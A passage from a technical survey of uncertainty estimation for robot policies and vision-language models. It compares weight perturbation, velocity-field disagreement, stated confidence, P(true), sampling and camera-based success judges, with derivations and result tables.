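where n is the number of inputs to the matrix, σ sets the strength of the noise, and P and Q are thin random matrices with 64 columns each. They compared the original policy with four perturbed versions, each of which stayed the same throughout an attempt. All five started from the same action noise, so any difference between their movements came from the weights. The score was the variance of the planned actions across the five versions, averaged over recent planning steps. The robot executed only the original policy's actions.

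The experiments included 6,000 simulated attempts with moved objects, altered scenes or altered object appearance, and 50 attempts on a real robot with a cup of an unfamiliar colour. The table gives AUROCs for separating failures from successes, averaged over 12 sets of tasks in the simulation. The familiarity score measures how much the policy's internal features differ from those in earlier successful attempts.

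| Score | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Weight perturbation, five versions | 0.866 | 0.862 |
| Variance of five resampled plans | 0.814 | 0.803 |
| Action-chunk entropy (ACE), five plans | 0.843 | 0.716 |
| Familiarity score | 0.736 | 0.948 |

Perturbation outperformed the variance of resampled plans on all 12 sets. Its average AUROC was 0.852 with only one perturbed version, so the advantage didn't come from using more runs. The evidence that perturbation outperforms ACE is weaker, because ACE had the higher AUROC on six of the 12 sets.

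The noise strength needs careful tuning. The best value for π₀.₅ was 0.6 in simulation but 0.1 on the real robot, where raising it to 0.3 lowered the AUROC from 0.75 to 0.40. Lee and Har chose the real-robot value using 20 successful and 10 failed attempts. The method requires no training, but tuning it requires some attempts with known outcomes, including failures.

### Deriving velocity-field disagreement

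Comparing finished movements from two ensemble members can make random variation look like disagreement. If both policies grasp a cup from the left or the right with equal probability, their sampled movements will often differ even though the policies are identical. Velocity-field disagreement (VFD), which Römer and colleagues derived for flow-matching policies, avoids this by comparing the members' velocities at the same unfinished action chunk.

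The derivation starts from mutual information and takes five steps:

1. Mutual information equals the average distance between each member's distribution of actions and the ensemble's average distribution. The distance here is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(p₁ ‖ p₂), which is the average of ln(p₁ / p₂) over actions drawn from p₁. It is zero if the distributions are identical.
2. The average distribution is hard to work with. But a member's KL divergence from the average is never more than the mean of its divergences from the individual members, so comparing members in pairs gives an upper bound.
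3. All members start from the same distribution of random noise, so the divergence is zero at flow time s = 0. The final divergence is therefore the total amount by which it grows between s = 0 and s = 1.
4. At each moment, the rate of growth is the average of (v₁ − v₂) · (∇ln p₁ − ∇ln p₂), where v₁ and v₂ are the two velocities and ∇ln p is the direction in which the log probability of the unfinished chunk rises fastest.
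5. When flow matching uses straight paths from noise to finished actions, the velocity determines this direction: ∇ln p = (s v − A) / (1 − s). At the same unfinished chunk A, the A terms cancel, and the difference between the directions is s / (1 − s) times the difference between the velocities.

Putting the last three steps together gives

KL(p₁ ‖ p₂) = ∫₀¹ s / (1 − s) × average of ‖v₁ − v₂‖² ds

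where the average is over unfinished chunks from the first member. The VFD score replaces the integral with a sum over the N steps that the policy takes anyway, and averages over all ordered pairs of different members:

VFD = 1 / (M(M − 1)N) × Σ_{i≠j} Σₛ s / (1 − s) × ‖vᵢ(Aₛ) − vⱼ(Aₛ)‖²

Here Aₛ is the chunk that member i has reached at flow time s, and the software averages the result over several random starts.

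The factor s / (1 − s) gives more weight to later steps. It is 0 at s = 0, 1 at s = 0.5 and 9 at s = 0.9, the last of ten steps. If the velocities differ by the same amount at every step, the last step contributes 47% of the score. In the researchers' tests, later steps were more informative about failures than earlier ones.

In the cup example, if both members divide their plans evenly between two good grasps, their velocities match everywhere and VFD is correctly zero. If one member always goes left and the other always goes right, VFD is large. VFD is also zero if both have learned the same wrong grasp, even though the cup slips.

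VFD isn't a probability and has no upper limit, although the mutual information of two members can't exceed 1 bit. The derivation also assumes exact velocities, but the networks only approximate them. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether VFD is useful.

### Comparing VFD with task success

Römer and colleagues tested VFD on ten long household tasks in the LIBERO simulation. They gave each policy new, randomly chosen demonstrations over 15 rounds. After each round, they averaged each uncertainty score over a task's starting scenes and compared the averages with the tasks' success rates.

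The three policies were SmolVLA, X-VLA and FastWAM, a six-billion-parameter model that also learns to predict video. Each ensemble had two members. The table gives rank correlations with the sign reversed, so 1 means the success rate always falls as uncertainty rises.

| Score | Policies needed | SmolVLA | X-VLA | FastWAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VFD | 2 | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Generative uncertainty (GU) | 2 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
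| Distance between sampled actions | 2 | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.12 |
| ACE | 1 | 0.31 | 0.14 | −0.29 |
| DECU | 2 | 0.31 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Token entropy | 1 | 0.10 | – | – |
| Perplexity | 1 | −0.04 | – | – |

GU, the closest competitor, starts both ensemble members from the same noise and fits a normal distribution to their finished actions. DECU compares velocities at a single point near the end of the flow. Token entropy and perplexity measure how well the policy's language component predicts its own input, which gives little information about the movement. These two metrics could be applied directly only to SmolVLA.

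VFD came first for all three policies, by 0.05 to 0.17. The results for FastWAM are less certain because VFD's standard deviation across three training runs was 0.17.

When Keller and colleagues independently repeated the experiment with SmolVLA, VFD had a similar correlation of 0.75, but simply counting the demonstrations for each task gave 0.82. At the start, the policy had been trained on demonstrations of only three of the ten tasks. It succeeded in 70 to 88% of attempts at those three and almost always failed at the other seven, so a score could correlate well just by distinguishing new tasks from familiar ones. Detecting new tasks is still useful, because a robot in a new kitchen has no such count available.

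Within single tasks, VFD's AUROC for predicting failures before the first movement was only 0.55 after ten rounds. Prediction was difficult partly because repeated attempts from the same starting scene often ended differently. These chance differences accounted for 44% of the variation in outcomes, and no score computed from the starting scene alone can predict them.

Another test of epistemic uncertainty is whether demonstrations help more where the score is high. Both teams used the scores to choose 75 demonstrations for SmolVLA, with these final success rates:

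| How the demonstrations were chosen | Römer and colleagues | Keller and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 54.6% | 54.7% |
| GU | 64.0% | 64.4% |
| VFD | 67.1% | 61.9% |

Choosing by disagreement helped in both studies, which supports the claim that these scores detect missing knowledge. The repeat study didn't reproduce VFD's lead over GU. Each study used three training runs per method, too few to settle which of the two is better.

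### What a second opinion costs

Römer and colleagues measured how long VFD takes on a real robot with SmolVLA, which needs 170 milliseconds to plan a movement without VFD. They also checked how well the score separated failures from successes in 152 attempts at three tasks with unfamiliar objects in the background. "Flow steps" is the number of steps at which the software compares velocities, and "plans" is the number of action chunks it generates for the comparison.

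| Source of disagreement | Flow steps | Plans | Balanced accuracy | Added time | Total time relative to the policy alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four members | 4 | 8 | 78% | 251 ms | 2.48× |
| Two members | 4 | 8 | 73% | 89 ms | 1.53× |
| Two members | 1 | 8 | 72% | 49 ms | 1.29× |
| Two members | 1 | 1 | 70% | 32 ms | 1.19× |
| Weight perturbation | 1 | 1 | 68% | 29 ms | 1.17× |

With the same settings, a two-member ensemble takes only 3 milliseconds longer than weight perturbation, because the perturbed copy also has to process the image and instruction again. Perturbation was three times faster than the standard ensemble mostly because it compared one plan at one step. Perturbing only the part that generates actions avoids the repeated processing and adds just 8% to the planning time, but balanced accuracy was then at most 62%. The main advantage of perturbation is that it doesn't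 require training and storing a second policy.

The differences in accuracy are uncertain because only 67 attempts failed, which gives the standard two-member ensemble a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. Comparisons between the five rows are somewhat more reliable because they all use the same attempts, but a two-point gap is still too small to establish that one method is better. The perturbation result may also be slightly optimistic if the researchers used these same attempts to choose the noise strength from more than 60 combinations.

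The robot executes 15 actions, or one second of movement, before it needs a new plan. Four ensemble members would add a quarter of a second to each planning step, which is acceptable at that pace but too slow for a robot that replans ten times a second. Adding more members made little difference to the correlations with task success, so a second member appears to provide most of the benefit on that measure.

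### Using one policy's own features

Disagreement between members is an indirect way of finding out whether the training data cover a situation. Keller and colleagues measure coverage directly with a Gaussian process, a Bayesian model that defines a distribution over functions instead of over network weights. Their method compares the policy's internal features z for the current scene with the features zᵢ of scenes from its training demonstrations. The similarity of two scenes is

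k(z, z′) = exp(−‖z − z′‖² / 2ℓ²)

where ℓ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The uncertainty score is

u(z) = 1 − kᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ k

The vector k contains the similarities between the current scene and each training scene, the matrix K contains those between the training scenes, and λ is a small constant. With a single training scene and a very small λ, the formula reduces to 1 − k². The score is then close to 0 for the training scene itself, 0.75 for a scene with a similarity of 0.5, and 1 for a scene with a similarity of 0.

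Fitting the method to a trained policy requires no outcomes and no further training. A faster version had a correlation of 0.77 with task success, about the same as VFD's 0.75 in the same experiment. Scoring 500 starting scenes took 0.8 minutes of GPU time, compared with 38.8 for VFD. Another version had a within-task AUROC of 0.61, slightly better than VFD's 0.55 but still low.

The faster version and VFD have similar averages, but their rank correlation within a task was only about 0.26, so they mostly flag different scenes as uncertain. The outcomes were too noisy to show which selection was better.

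This method shares a weakness with fine-tuned copies. If the policy computes the same features for a table with a glass and an empty table, both scenes will score as equally familiar. Unfamiliar scenes can also be harmless, for example when slight image noise changes the features but doesn't affect whether the robot succeeds.

### Predicting the variance directly

A policy can also learn to output an uncertainty estimate along with its action. Lao Beyer and Karaman (2026), in *Flow Matching with Uncertainty Quantification and Guidance*, extend flow matching so that the network predicts both a velocity v and a variance σ² for each number it generates. Without a correction described below, the training loss for a target velocity u is

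Loss = (v − u)² / (2σ²) + ln σ

A small σ increases the loss from errors, and the second term discourages the network from making σ large everywhere. If the squared error for some kind of input averages e², the loss is lowest when σ² = e², so the network learns how large its errors tend to be for that kind of input.

To get the uncertainty of the finished output, the software carries the variance through the flow. For a step of size δ,

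Variance(s + δ) ≈ variance(s) + δ²σ² + 2δ × covariance(A, v)

The covariance term shows whether the flow amplifies or dampens earlier errors. Estimating it takes some extra computation, but the method needs only one set of weights.

The meaning of σ² depends on the target. In training, each unfinished chunk comes from one demonstration, and the target velocity points towards that demonstration. In the cup example, half the targets lead 2 cm to the left and half lead 2 cm to the right. At the start of the flow, the best velocity is the average of the two, and the predicted standard deviation is 2 cm even though both grasps work. Lao Beyer and Karaman add a correction that estimates and subtracts this variation, so that σ² reflects only the network's error. They tested the method on generated images but not on robots, and images with higher predicted variance tended to have lower quality.

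Lou, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *LM-X*, built a variance output into a six-billion-parameter VLA, using a loss without the correction. They state that this variance doesn't isolate epistemic uncertainty. For tests on seven real tasks, they set an alarm threshold that would wrongly flag 10% of successful attempts. Warnings came an average of 1.54 seconds before failure when the model had first trained on more than 20,000 hours of robot data, and 0.93 seconds when it had trained only on the test tasks. This shows that broader training improves the warning, but it doesn't show that predicted variance works better than an ensemble.

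Both versions leave out uncertainty about the weights. The same network predicts the action and the variance, and the variance can be wrong too. The network learns to predict large errors only for the kinds of input it has seen in training. When a new kitchen produces features unlike any in the training data, the loss does not force the predicted variance to rise. A second ensemble member can at least predict a different movement, if training has given it different weights.

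### Little evidence for robots' question-answering models

Most of the robot experiments above concern policies. Researchers have tested dropout, Laplace approximations and adapter ensembles mainly on text and on images unrelated to robots, so there is little evidence about how well these methods work for VLMs that answer a robot's questions or judge its attempts.

*Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) compares all three on language models, usually with ten samples per question for the methods that need sampling. *ST-LoRA* (2026) applies adapter ensembles to agricultural images and notes that earlier tests covered only image classification and language. *Post-hoc Probabilistic Vision-Language Models* (2024) estimates a posterior, without further training, for models such as CLIP, which match images with text but don't write answers.

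The model most similar to a success judge is the reward model in *RewardUQ* (2026), which scores a language model's answers. One method in the paper gives each ensemble member its own adapter and output layer. The same design would suit a robot's judge that answers "true" or "false". Each member would give a probability in one run, and the software could calculate the mutual information exactly as in the mug example, without sampling answers. Five members would need five runs but only one stored copy of the large base model.

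The members of such a judge might disagree about whether a mug hanging over the edge of a shelf counts as a success if their training never covered that case. They would be less likely to disagree when the base model fails to detect a glass, for the reason given above. A developer could test both cases with a few hundred labelled recordings, which would also show whether disagreement predicts errors better than a single judge's probability does.

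## Stated confidence compared with sampling

A robot's software can ask a VLM how sure it is of an answer. This takes one or two model runs, while sampling often takes ten or more. The model can state its confidence as a number or phrase, which is called verbalized confidence. It can also judge whether its answer is true, and the software then reads the probability the model assigns to "true", called P(true). Both methods use the same weights for the answer and the judgement. If a shadow makes an open drawer look closed, the model may say the drawer is closed and then judge that answer to be correct.

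### Ways to ask

| Method | What the software asks for | Model runs | Needs token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number | An answer and a confidence from 0 to 100 | 1 | No |
| Second pass | A confidence for an answer the model has already given | 2 | No |
| Several candidates | The K best answers, each with a probability | 1 | No |
| Permission to abstain | An answer, or "unknown" if the model can't answer confidently | 1 | No |
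| P(true) | A verdict on whether the model's own answer is true or false | 2 | Yes |

Models don't always give a number when asked how confident they are. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) showed the model the question and its answer again and asked for only a number from 0 to 100. Between 4 and 11% of the replies contained no number, typically because the model wrote something like "somewhat confident" instead.

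Asking for several candidate answers makes the model consider alternatives. Asked about a drawer, it might reply "closed, 60%; slightly open, 30%; open, 10%". Letting the model abstain gives only two levels of confidence, so this method can't rank the answers the model does give.

For P(true), the software shows the model the question and its answer, and asks whether the answer is "(A) True" or "(B) False". It then computes

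P(true) = p("true") / (p("true") + p("false"))

If the model assigns a probability of 0.54 to "true" and 0.06 to "false", P(true) is 0.54 / 0.60 = 0.9. When a provider hides token probabilities, the software can ask the model for the verdict several times and use the share of "true" replies. But this is also sampling, and it takes about as many runs as sampling the answer itself.

### Why most VLAs can't be asked

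Developers usually build a VLA from a VLM but train it to produce motor commands instead of text, so it can't answer a question about its confidence. A confidence score has to come from its outputs or internal features. Zollo and Zemel use token probabilities, and Huang and colleagues use their familiarity score. *SAFE* (2025) adapted uncertainty methods from language models to VLAs as baselines, using token probabilities and disagreement between samples.

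A VLA that can still write text could state its confidence as a number, but that number might not reflect the movement it has planned. A separate VLM could also predict whether the VLA will succeed. It might recognize a cluttered table, but it would have no information about whether the VLA had learned to grasp a cup by a handle on the left.

### Asking agents in Minecraft

Some embodied agents use a VLM or a language model to choose high-level actions, and these models can be asked how confident they are. *Uncertainty in Action* (Yu, Shah and colleagues, 2025) tested three such agents in the video game Minecraft. The 30 tasks ranged from finding a pig to obtaining a diamond, with 10 each rated easy, medium and hard. The agents used GPT-4V and two models fine-tuned for Minecraft, MineLLM and STEVE. All three models are several generations old, so the absolute numbers are weak evidence about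 current models.

At each step, the agent stated its confidence in what it perceived and in its planned action. The researchers averaged these numbers over the steps of five attempts. They compared a plain request with four other prompts, which asked the agent to make a second pass, reason step by step, plan first, or list several candidates.

Another test added two steps to plain prompting. The agent sampled several possible actions and reinterpreted the scene from different perspectives, for example by concentrating on one object. It then used this information when it stated its confidence.

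| Prompt | GPT-4V ECE | GPT-4V AUROC | MineLLM ECE | MineLLM AUROC | STEVE ECE | STEVE AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.27 | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| Second pass | 0.21 | 0.76 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.69 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.16 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.72 |
| Plan first | 0.15 | 0.82 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.67 |
| Several candidates | 0.17 | 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.68 |
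| Plain, with sampled actions and reinterpretations | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.69 |

Every alternative improved on plain prompting for all three models. GPT-4V's expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.27 to 0.15 when it planned first. Adding sampled actions and reinterpretations to the plain prompt helped GPT-4V almost as much as structured reasoning did, but required more model runs.

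The smaller differences in the table may be due to chance. If averaging leaves one score per task, each result comes from only 30 scores, and an AUROC near 0.75 would have a standard error of about 0.09. In a separate test, the researchers repeated each technique up to 15 times. With no repetitions, all three should have had the same ECE, but the reported values were 0.18, 0.25 and 0.23. The tasks also varied widely in difficulty, so an agent could achieve a good AUROC by recognizing that diamonds are harder to get than pigs.

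Yu and colleagues combined sampling with stated confidence without comparing the two. They fed the sampled actions back to the model, but didn't test how well agreement among those actions predicted success.

### Stated numbers, P(true) and sampling on still images

In September 2026, Seifi and colleagues tested stated confidence and sampling on the same answers about images, using twelve open VLMs. The table gives the average AUROCs.

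| Method | Model runs | Short answers | Sentences | Long answers | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number | 1 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Permission to abstain | 1 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| P(true) | 2 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Semantic entropy, 10 samples | 11 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Kernel language entropy, 10 samples | 11 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

Stated confidence did poorly mainly because about 81% of the numbers that the software could read were the maximum, whether or not the answer was right. In addition, 9.6% of replies didn't follow the requested format. Larger models didn't solve either problem.

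An example shows how this limits the AUROC. Suppose a model is right 61% of the time, the average in this study, and states 100% confidence in 90% of its right answers and 70% of its wrong ones. It then states 100% confidence in 82% of its answers. In 63% of the pairs of one right and one wrong answer, both get 100%, so the pair counts as a tie. Even if the model ranks the remaining pairs fairly well, its AUROC is only about 0.60.

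P(true) avoids this problem because it uses the probability the model assigns to the reply "true" rather than a number the model writes. Two models can both reply "true" when one assigns it a probability of 0.7 and the other 0.99. P(true) matched semantic entropy's AUROC with two model runs instead of 11. With errors allowed in 20% of the answers it acted on, the robot could act on 45% of all answers using P(true), 46% using kernel language entropy and 28% using stated confidence.

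Without recalibration, neither stated numbers nor P(true) gave reliable probabilities, with ECEs of 0.29 and 0.25 respectively. P(true) also needed different thresholds for different kinds of questions. The researchers chose one threshold for each model on a mixture of all the benchmarks and used it to label answers as right or wrong. On ScienceQA's multiple-choice questions, 64% of these labels were correct. Labelling every answer as right would have been correct 85% of the time.

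### When P(true) beats sampling

P(true) had a higher AUROC than kernel language entropy on sentence-length answers (0.72 versus 0.68). Seifi and colleagues suggest this is because such an answer usually contains one fact, which a single verdict can cover. The comparison used only 200 questions.

P(true) also improved with model size. Its average AUROC rose from 0.66 for models with two billion parameters to 0.71 for those with seven or eight billion and 0.75 for the largest. Kernel language entropy stayed between 0.73 and 0.75. The table shows the AUROCs for the four largest models over all benchmarks.

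| Model | P(true) | Kernel language entropy |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2, 26 billion parameters | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3-VL, 32 billion | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| InternVL3.5, 38 billion | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2-VL, 72 billion | 0.77 | 0.77 |

P(true) is clearly ahead for only one of the four. For the other three, the two methods are about equal, but P(true) needs much less compute. The ranking changes more clearly on long answers, where P(true) averaged 0.76 for these large models and kernel language entropy averaged 0.72. For smaller models, sampling was still better on long answers.

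P(true) performs worst on one-word answers. On MM-Vet, its AUROC was 0.63 when the models answered briefly and 0.73 when they answered the same questions in detail. Kernel language entropy scored 0.81 on the brief answers and 0.75 on the detailed ones. The researchers attribute P(true)'s lower score on brief answers to a single word giving the model little to evaluate.

P(true) did better on multiple-choice questions, which are closer to the questions that come up in robot tasks. Its AUROC on ScienceQA was 0.77, compared with 0.79 for semantic entropy, and both had 0.68 on the harder MMMU. P(true) can also rank answers on which all ten samples agree, whereas semantic entropy gives them all the same score.

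For yes/no questions, P(true) may add little information beyond the probability of the answer. Asking whether "yes" is a true answer to "Is the drawer closed?" is nearly the same as asking the original question again. Seifi and colleagues didn't test yes/no questions separately, so a developer would need to check whether running the model a second time is worthwhile.

### How the scoring protocol can change the winner

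The result of a comparison can depend on how researchers measure each score. Kim and Kang (2026) showed this with text questions in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*. They compared stated confidence with token confidence, the average probability of the tokens in the answer, for five open language models on each of four question sets.

For each question, the researchers kept the answer, stated confidence and right-or-wrong label fixed, and changed only the text that preceded the answer when they measured its token probability. One version used only the question. Another used the full prompt that had produced the answer, which asked for a best guess and the probability that it was right.

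| Score | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.70 |
| Token confidence after the question alone | 0.57 |
| Token confidence after the full prompt | 0.76 |

Stated confidence appears to be the better score when the prompt contains only the question, but the worse one when the full prompt is used. Kim and Kang found that the better score changed in 8 of the 20 combinations, counting only cases in which the lead was statistically clear both times. The average token confidence rose from 0.15 to 0.73, so a threshold that suits one prompt can be useless with another. Most of the effect came from the instructions in the prompt, and it also appeared in models with up to 72 billion parameters.

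This study didn't test sampling. Agreement among sampled answers can also change with the prompt's wording. But if the robot uses the same prompt for its samples and its main answer, it avoids the mismatch that lowered token confidence in this study.

In the image comparison by Seifi and colleagues, temperature and the number of samples also affected how P(true) compared with entropy measures. On short answers, P(true) beat token entropy measured at a temperature of 0.1 but not at 1. Over all benchmarks, it beat semantic entropy with five samples and matched it with ten.

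Researchers also differ in how they treat replies that contain no usable number. Seifi and colleagues assign the highest possible uncertainty. *Instinct vs. Reflection* (Dang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) assigns a confidence of 50%, and *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* leaves such cases out. If a model tends to omit the number when its answer is wrong, assigning the highest uncertainty will make stated confidence look better than leaving those cases out.

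Kim and Kang also found that stated confidence is a weak check on answers from another source. They gave the models a correct answer and another model's plausible wrong answer to the same question. On average, stated confidence was only 0.06 higher for the correct answer. It was lower for the correct answer in 22% of pairs and equal in 46%. A robot that asks one VLM how confident it is in another VLM's answer could have the same problem. It may learn more by having both VLMs answer the question independently and checking whether they agree.

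### Combining scores

Different scores can detect different errors, so combining them may work better than choosing one. Seifi and colleagues propose a method that takes three model runs:

1. The model gives its main answer.
2. If the answer has at most five words, the software generates it again at a temperature of 1 and measures the token entropy. If it is longer, the software computes P(true).
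3. The model answers the question once more with permission to say "unknown". If it does, the software ranks the main answer below all others.

This method had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.74 for kernel language entropy, and used about a quarter of the compute. Permission to abstain had an AUROC of only 0.60 by itself, but it detected some errors that the other scores missed. Adding it raised the AUROC on short answers from 0.76 to 0.81.

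However, the share of answers the models could give at a 20% error rate hardly improved. It was 48% with or without the third step, compared with 46% for kernel language entropy. The "unknown" replies probably flagged mostly answers the robot would already have rejected at that error rate. The method also needs token probabilities, so it doesn't work with models that don't provide them.

Dang and colleagues combine token confidence with stated confidence for multiple-choice questions about images. The model gives a probability for each option, and the software also reads the token probability of each option. It then computes five numbers: the two confidences, how closely they agree, the gap between the two most probable options, and the negative entropy over all options. Logistic regression turns these into a probability that the answer is right:

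Probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−(b + Σⱼ wⱼ φⱼ)))

Here φⱼ are the five numbers, with the first three converted to log odds. The weights wⱼ can't be negative, so raising any of the five never lowers the result. Finally, the software adjusts b until the average probability equals the model's accuracy.

For GPT-4o on the MMStar benchmark, token confidence had an ECE of 0.28, stated confidence 0.22 and the combined score 0.08. The combined score's lower error isn't surprising, because the researchers fitted that score to labelled answers and didn't recalibrate the other two.

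Combining stated confidence with token confidence didn't consistently rank answers better than using one score alone. Across six models and three general benchmarks, the combination had a higher AUROC than the better single score in nine of 18 cases and a lower one in the other nine. For GPT-4o on MMStar, the AUROC was 0.73 for the combination, 0.74 for token confidence alone and 0.59 for stated confidence alone.

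The same regression could also include the share of sampled answers that agree. This would combine sampling with stated confidence, but it would require labelled examples from the robot's own tasks.

### Training models to state better confidence

Developers can also train a model to state more accurate numbers. One approach uses reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for some outputs and penalizes it for others. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence, the reward can be

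Reward = y − (c − y)²

The second term is the Brier score for one answer, so the model gets the highest average reward if its stated confidence equals its true chance of being right.

Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026), in *VL-Calibration*, extended this approach to VLMs. Their model first describes the image and states its confidence in the description. It then reasons about the question and states its confidence in the reasoning. The software combines the two numbers with a harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower one:

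Confidence = 2 × visual × reasoning / (visual + reasoning)

For example, a visual confidence of 0.9 and a reasoning confidence of 0.3 give 0.45, while an ordinary average would give 0.6.

The training data had no labels for whether the descriptions were right, so the researchers instead hid 80% of the image and measured how much the model's token probabilities changed. A large change suggests that the description depends on the image. They combined the size of this change with the entropy of the description's tokens, and rewarded the model for matching its visual confidence to the result.

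They trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model on 12,000 problems and tested it on 13 benchmarks, mainly of visual maths and reasoning.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52% | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Trained with a single confidence number | 70% | 0.17 | 0.69 |
| VL-Calibration | 73% | 0.10 | 0.76 |

Part of the lower ECE comes from better accuracy. Before training, the model was overconfident by about 0.42, so its average stated confidence was around 0.94. If it had kept stating 0.94 as its accuracy rose to 73%, its ECE would have been about 0.21. The rest of the improvement must come from changes in its stated confidence. Its AUROC also rose from near chance to a useful level, so its stated confidence became better at separating correct answers from wrong ones, rather than only lower overall.

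### What a trained model's number responds to

In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's stated confidence depends on its own reasoning. They replaced the model's description of the image with a different one and left the image, reasoning and answer unchanged. They then measured how much the probabilities of the possible confidence scores changed.

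There was almost no change in about 40% of comparisons before VL-Calibration training and in 82 to 90% after it. Replacing the answer had almost no effect in 58 to 72% of comparisons before training and in 78 to 89% after it.

The researchers also blocked the model's access to parts of its reasoning. Confidence fell slightly as they blocked more, but rose again when they blocked everything. It also did not consistently fall after the model wrote phrases such as "wait" or "let me recheck". This last result is weaker evidence, because rechecking may correct a mistake and so justify the model's confidence.

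Trained models do respond to the image itself. When Xiao and colleagues removed the images from a set of maths problems, their trained model's average stated confidence fell from 0.83 to 0.22, while the original model's fell only from 0.93 to 0.70. These findings are compatible if the trained model bases its stated confidence mainly on the image and the question, and only slightly on what it has written about them.

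Such a number can still show which questions are hard. A robot could learn from it that the model often makes mistakes about drawers in dim light. But the number may not reveal a mistake in a particular answer, such as when the model describes a gap above the drawer and then concludes that the drawer is closed. Repeated sampling is more likely to reveal this kind of mistake, because other lines of reasoning may avoid it and reach a different answer.

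### Missing tests on proprietary models and robots

The poor results for stated numbers come from open models, and some proprietary models do much better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 proprietary models 200 text-only multiple-choice questions and had them state a probability with each answer. The questions covered spatial reasoning, calculations, exact words from books, and facts that a model couldn't know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk on a particular day.

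Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. Gemini answered 82.7% of the questions correctly, so a constant forecast of 0.827 would have scored 0.143. Its stated confidences therefore contained information about which answers were right. Claude's stated confidences covered the whole range, while those of the open VLMs were mostly at the maximum.

Five of the 15 models had Brier scores worse than 0.1875, the score a model would get by guessing among four options and always stating 25% confidence. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score, 0.367, so developers can't assume that a recent proprietary model's stated confidence is useful. The good scores may come partly from telling question types apart, because it is easy to recognise that a calculation is answerable and a question about the colour of a kiosk is not.

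There is some evidence that reasoning with images also improves calibration. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found in *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* that VLMs' stated confidence was often miscalibrated, but models that reason with images were consistently better calibrated than others.

No published study appears to have tested whether stated confidence or sampling better predicts the errors of current proprietary VLMs. *More Than Meets the Eye* (2026) collected stated confidence scores and ten sampled choices per item from GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. But it used the samples to check whether they correlated with the stated scores, which doesn't show which better predicts errors.

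A direct comparison also seems to be missing for robot recordings and first-person video. In the closest study, *VISOR* (Saurabh, Valle and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash judged 1,032 videos of simulated robot attempts. Uncertainty scores calculated from the models' outputs correlated only weakly with whether the judgements were right. The prompts requested only a verdict. Since the videos already have labels, a researcher could compare stated confidence with sampling by also requesting a confidence and drawing several verdicts for each video.

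## Judging scenes, progress and success from camera images

Suppose a robot has just put a mug on a shelf, and its software prompts a VLM with the question "Is the mug fully on the shelf?" The robot's gripper still blocks the camera's view of where the mug's base meets the shelf edge. In the image, a mug standing safely looks the same as one about to fall.

### From camera frames to a decision

A judgment like this takes four steps. The settings below are those of RoboJev, Chen's success judge.

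1. The software picks ten evenly spaced frames of the attempt from the main camera and adds the last frame from any other camera.
2. It gives the VLM these frames and the instruction, and asks whether the robot had completed the task by the end. A dropped object or a wrong placement counts as failure.
3. It turns the VLM's scores for "true" and "false" into a probability of success.
4. It compares this probability with a threshold. Above the threshold, the robot might start its next task. Below it, the robot might look again, retry or call a person.

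Suppose that 70% of the mugs that look like this from the front are fully on the shelf. The best possible judge of this image would then give success a probability of 0.7. Drawing ten answers can't improve on that. Because the image is the same whether the mug is on the shelf or hanging over the edge, the model is equally likely to produce any given set of answers in both cases:

P(ten answers | on the shelf) = P(ten answers | over the edge)

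By Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing the answers are the odds before, multiplied by the ratio of these two probabilities:

Odds after = (0.7 / 0.3) × 1

The probability stays at 0.7 even if all ten answers are "yes". More samples help only when the model sometimes misreads something visible in the image.

A camera at the side of the shelf can provide the missing information. Suppose a judgment based on its image is right 90% of the time, wherever the mug is. A "yes" then raises the probability to 0.63 / 0.66 ≈ 0.95, and a "no" lowers it to 0.07 / 0.34 ≈ 0.21.

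| Evidence | Probability that the mug is fully on the shelf | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| One answer from the front | 0.70 | 70% |
| Ten answers from the front | 0.70 | 70% |
| One answer from the front and one from the side | 0.95 or 0.21 | 90% |

### Adding cameras

In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested how judges perform when evidence is missing. Their benchmark has 1,117 videos of real robots performing 52 tasks, with up to three cameras per attempt. Annotators marked when each task advanced or had a setback, and whether each camera showed enough to judge this. About a third of the videos gave only partial evidence.

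The researchers tested 27 judges on whether the task had advanced or fallen back from one second to the next. They used Macro-F1, which averages a score for advances and a score for setbacks. Each score combines the share of real changes that the judge detects with the share of its reports that are right. Nine in ten changes were advances, so a judge that always answers "advance" gets about 0.47.

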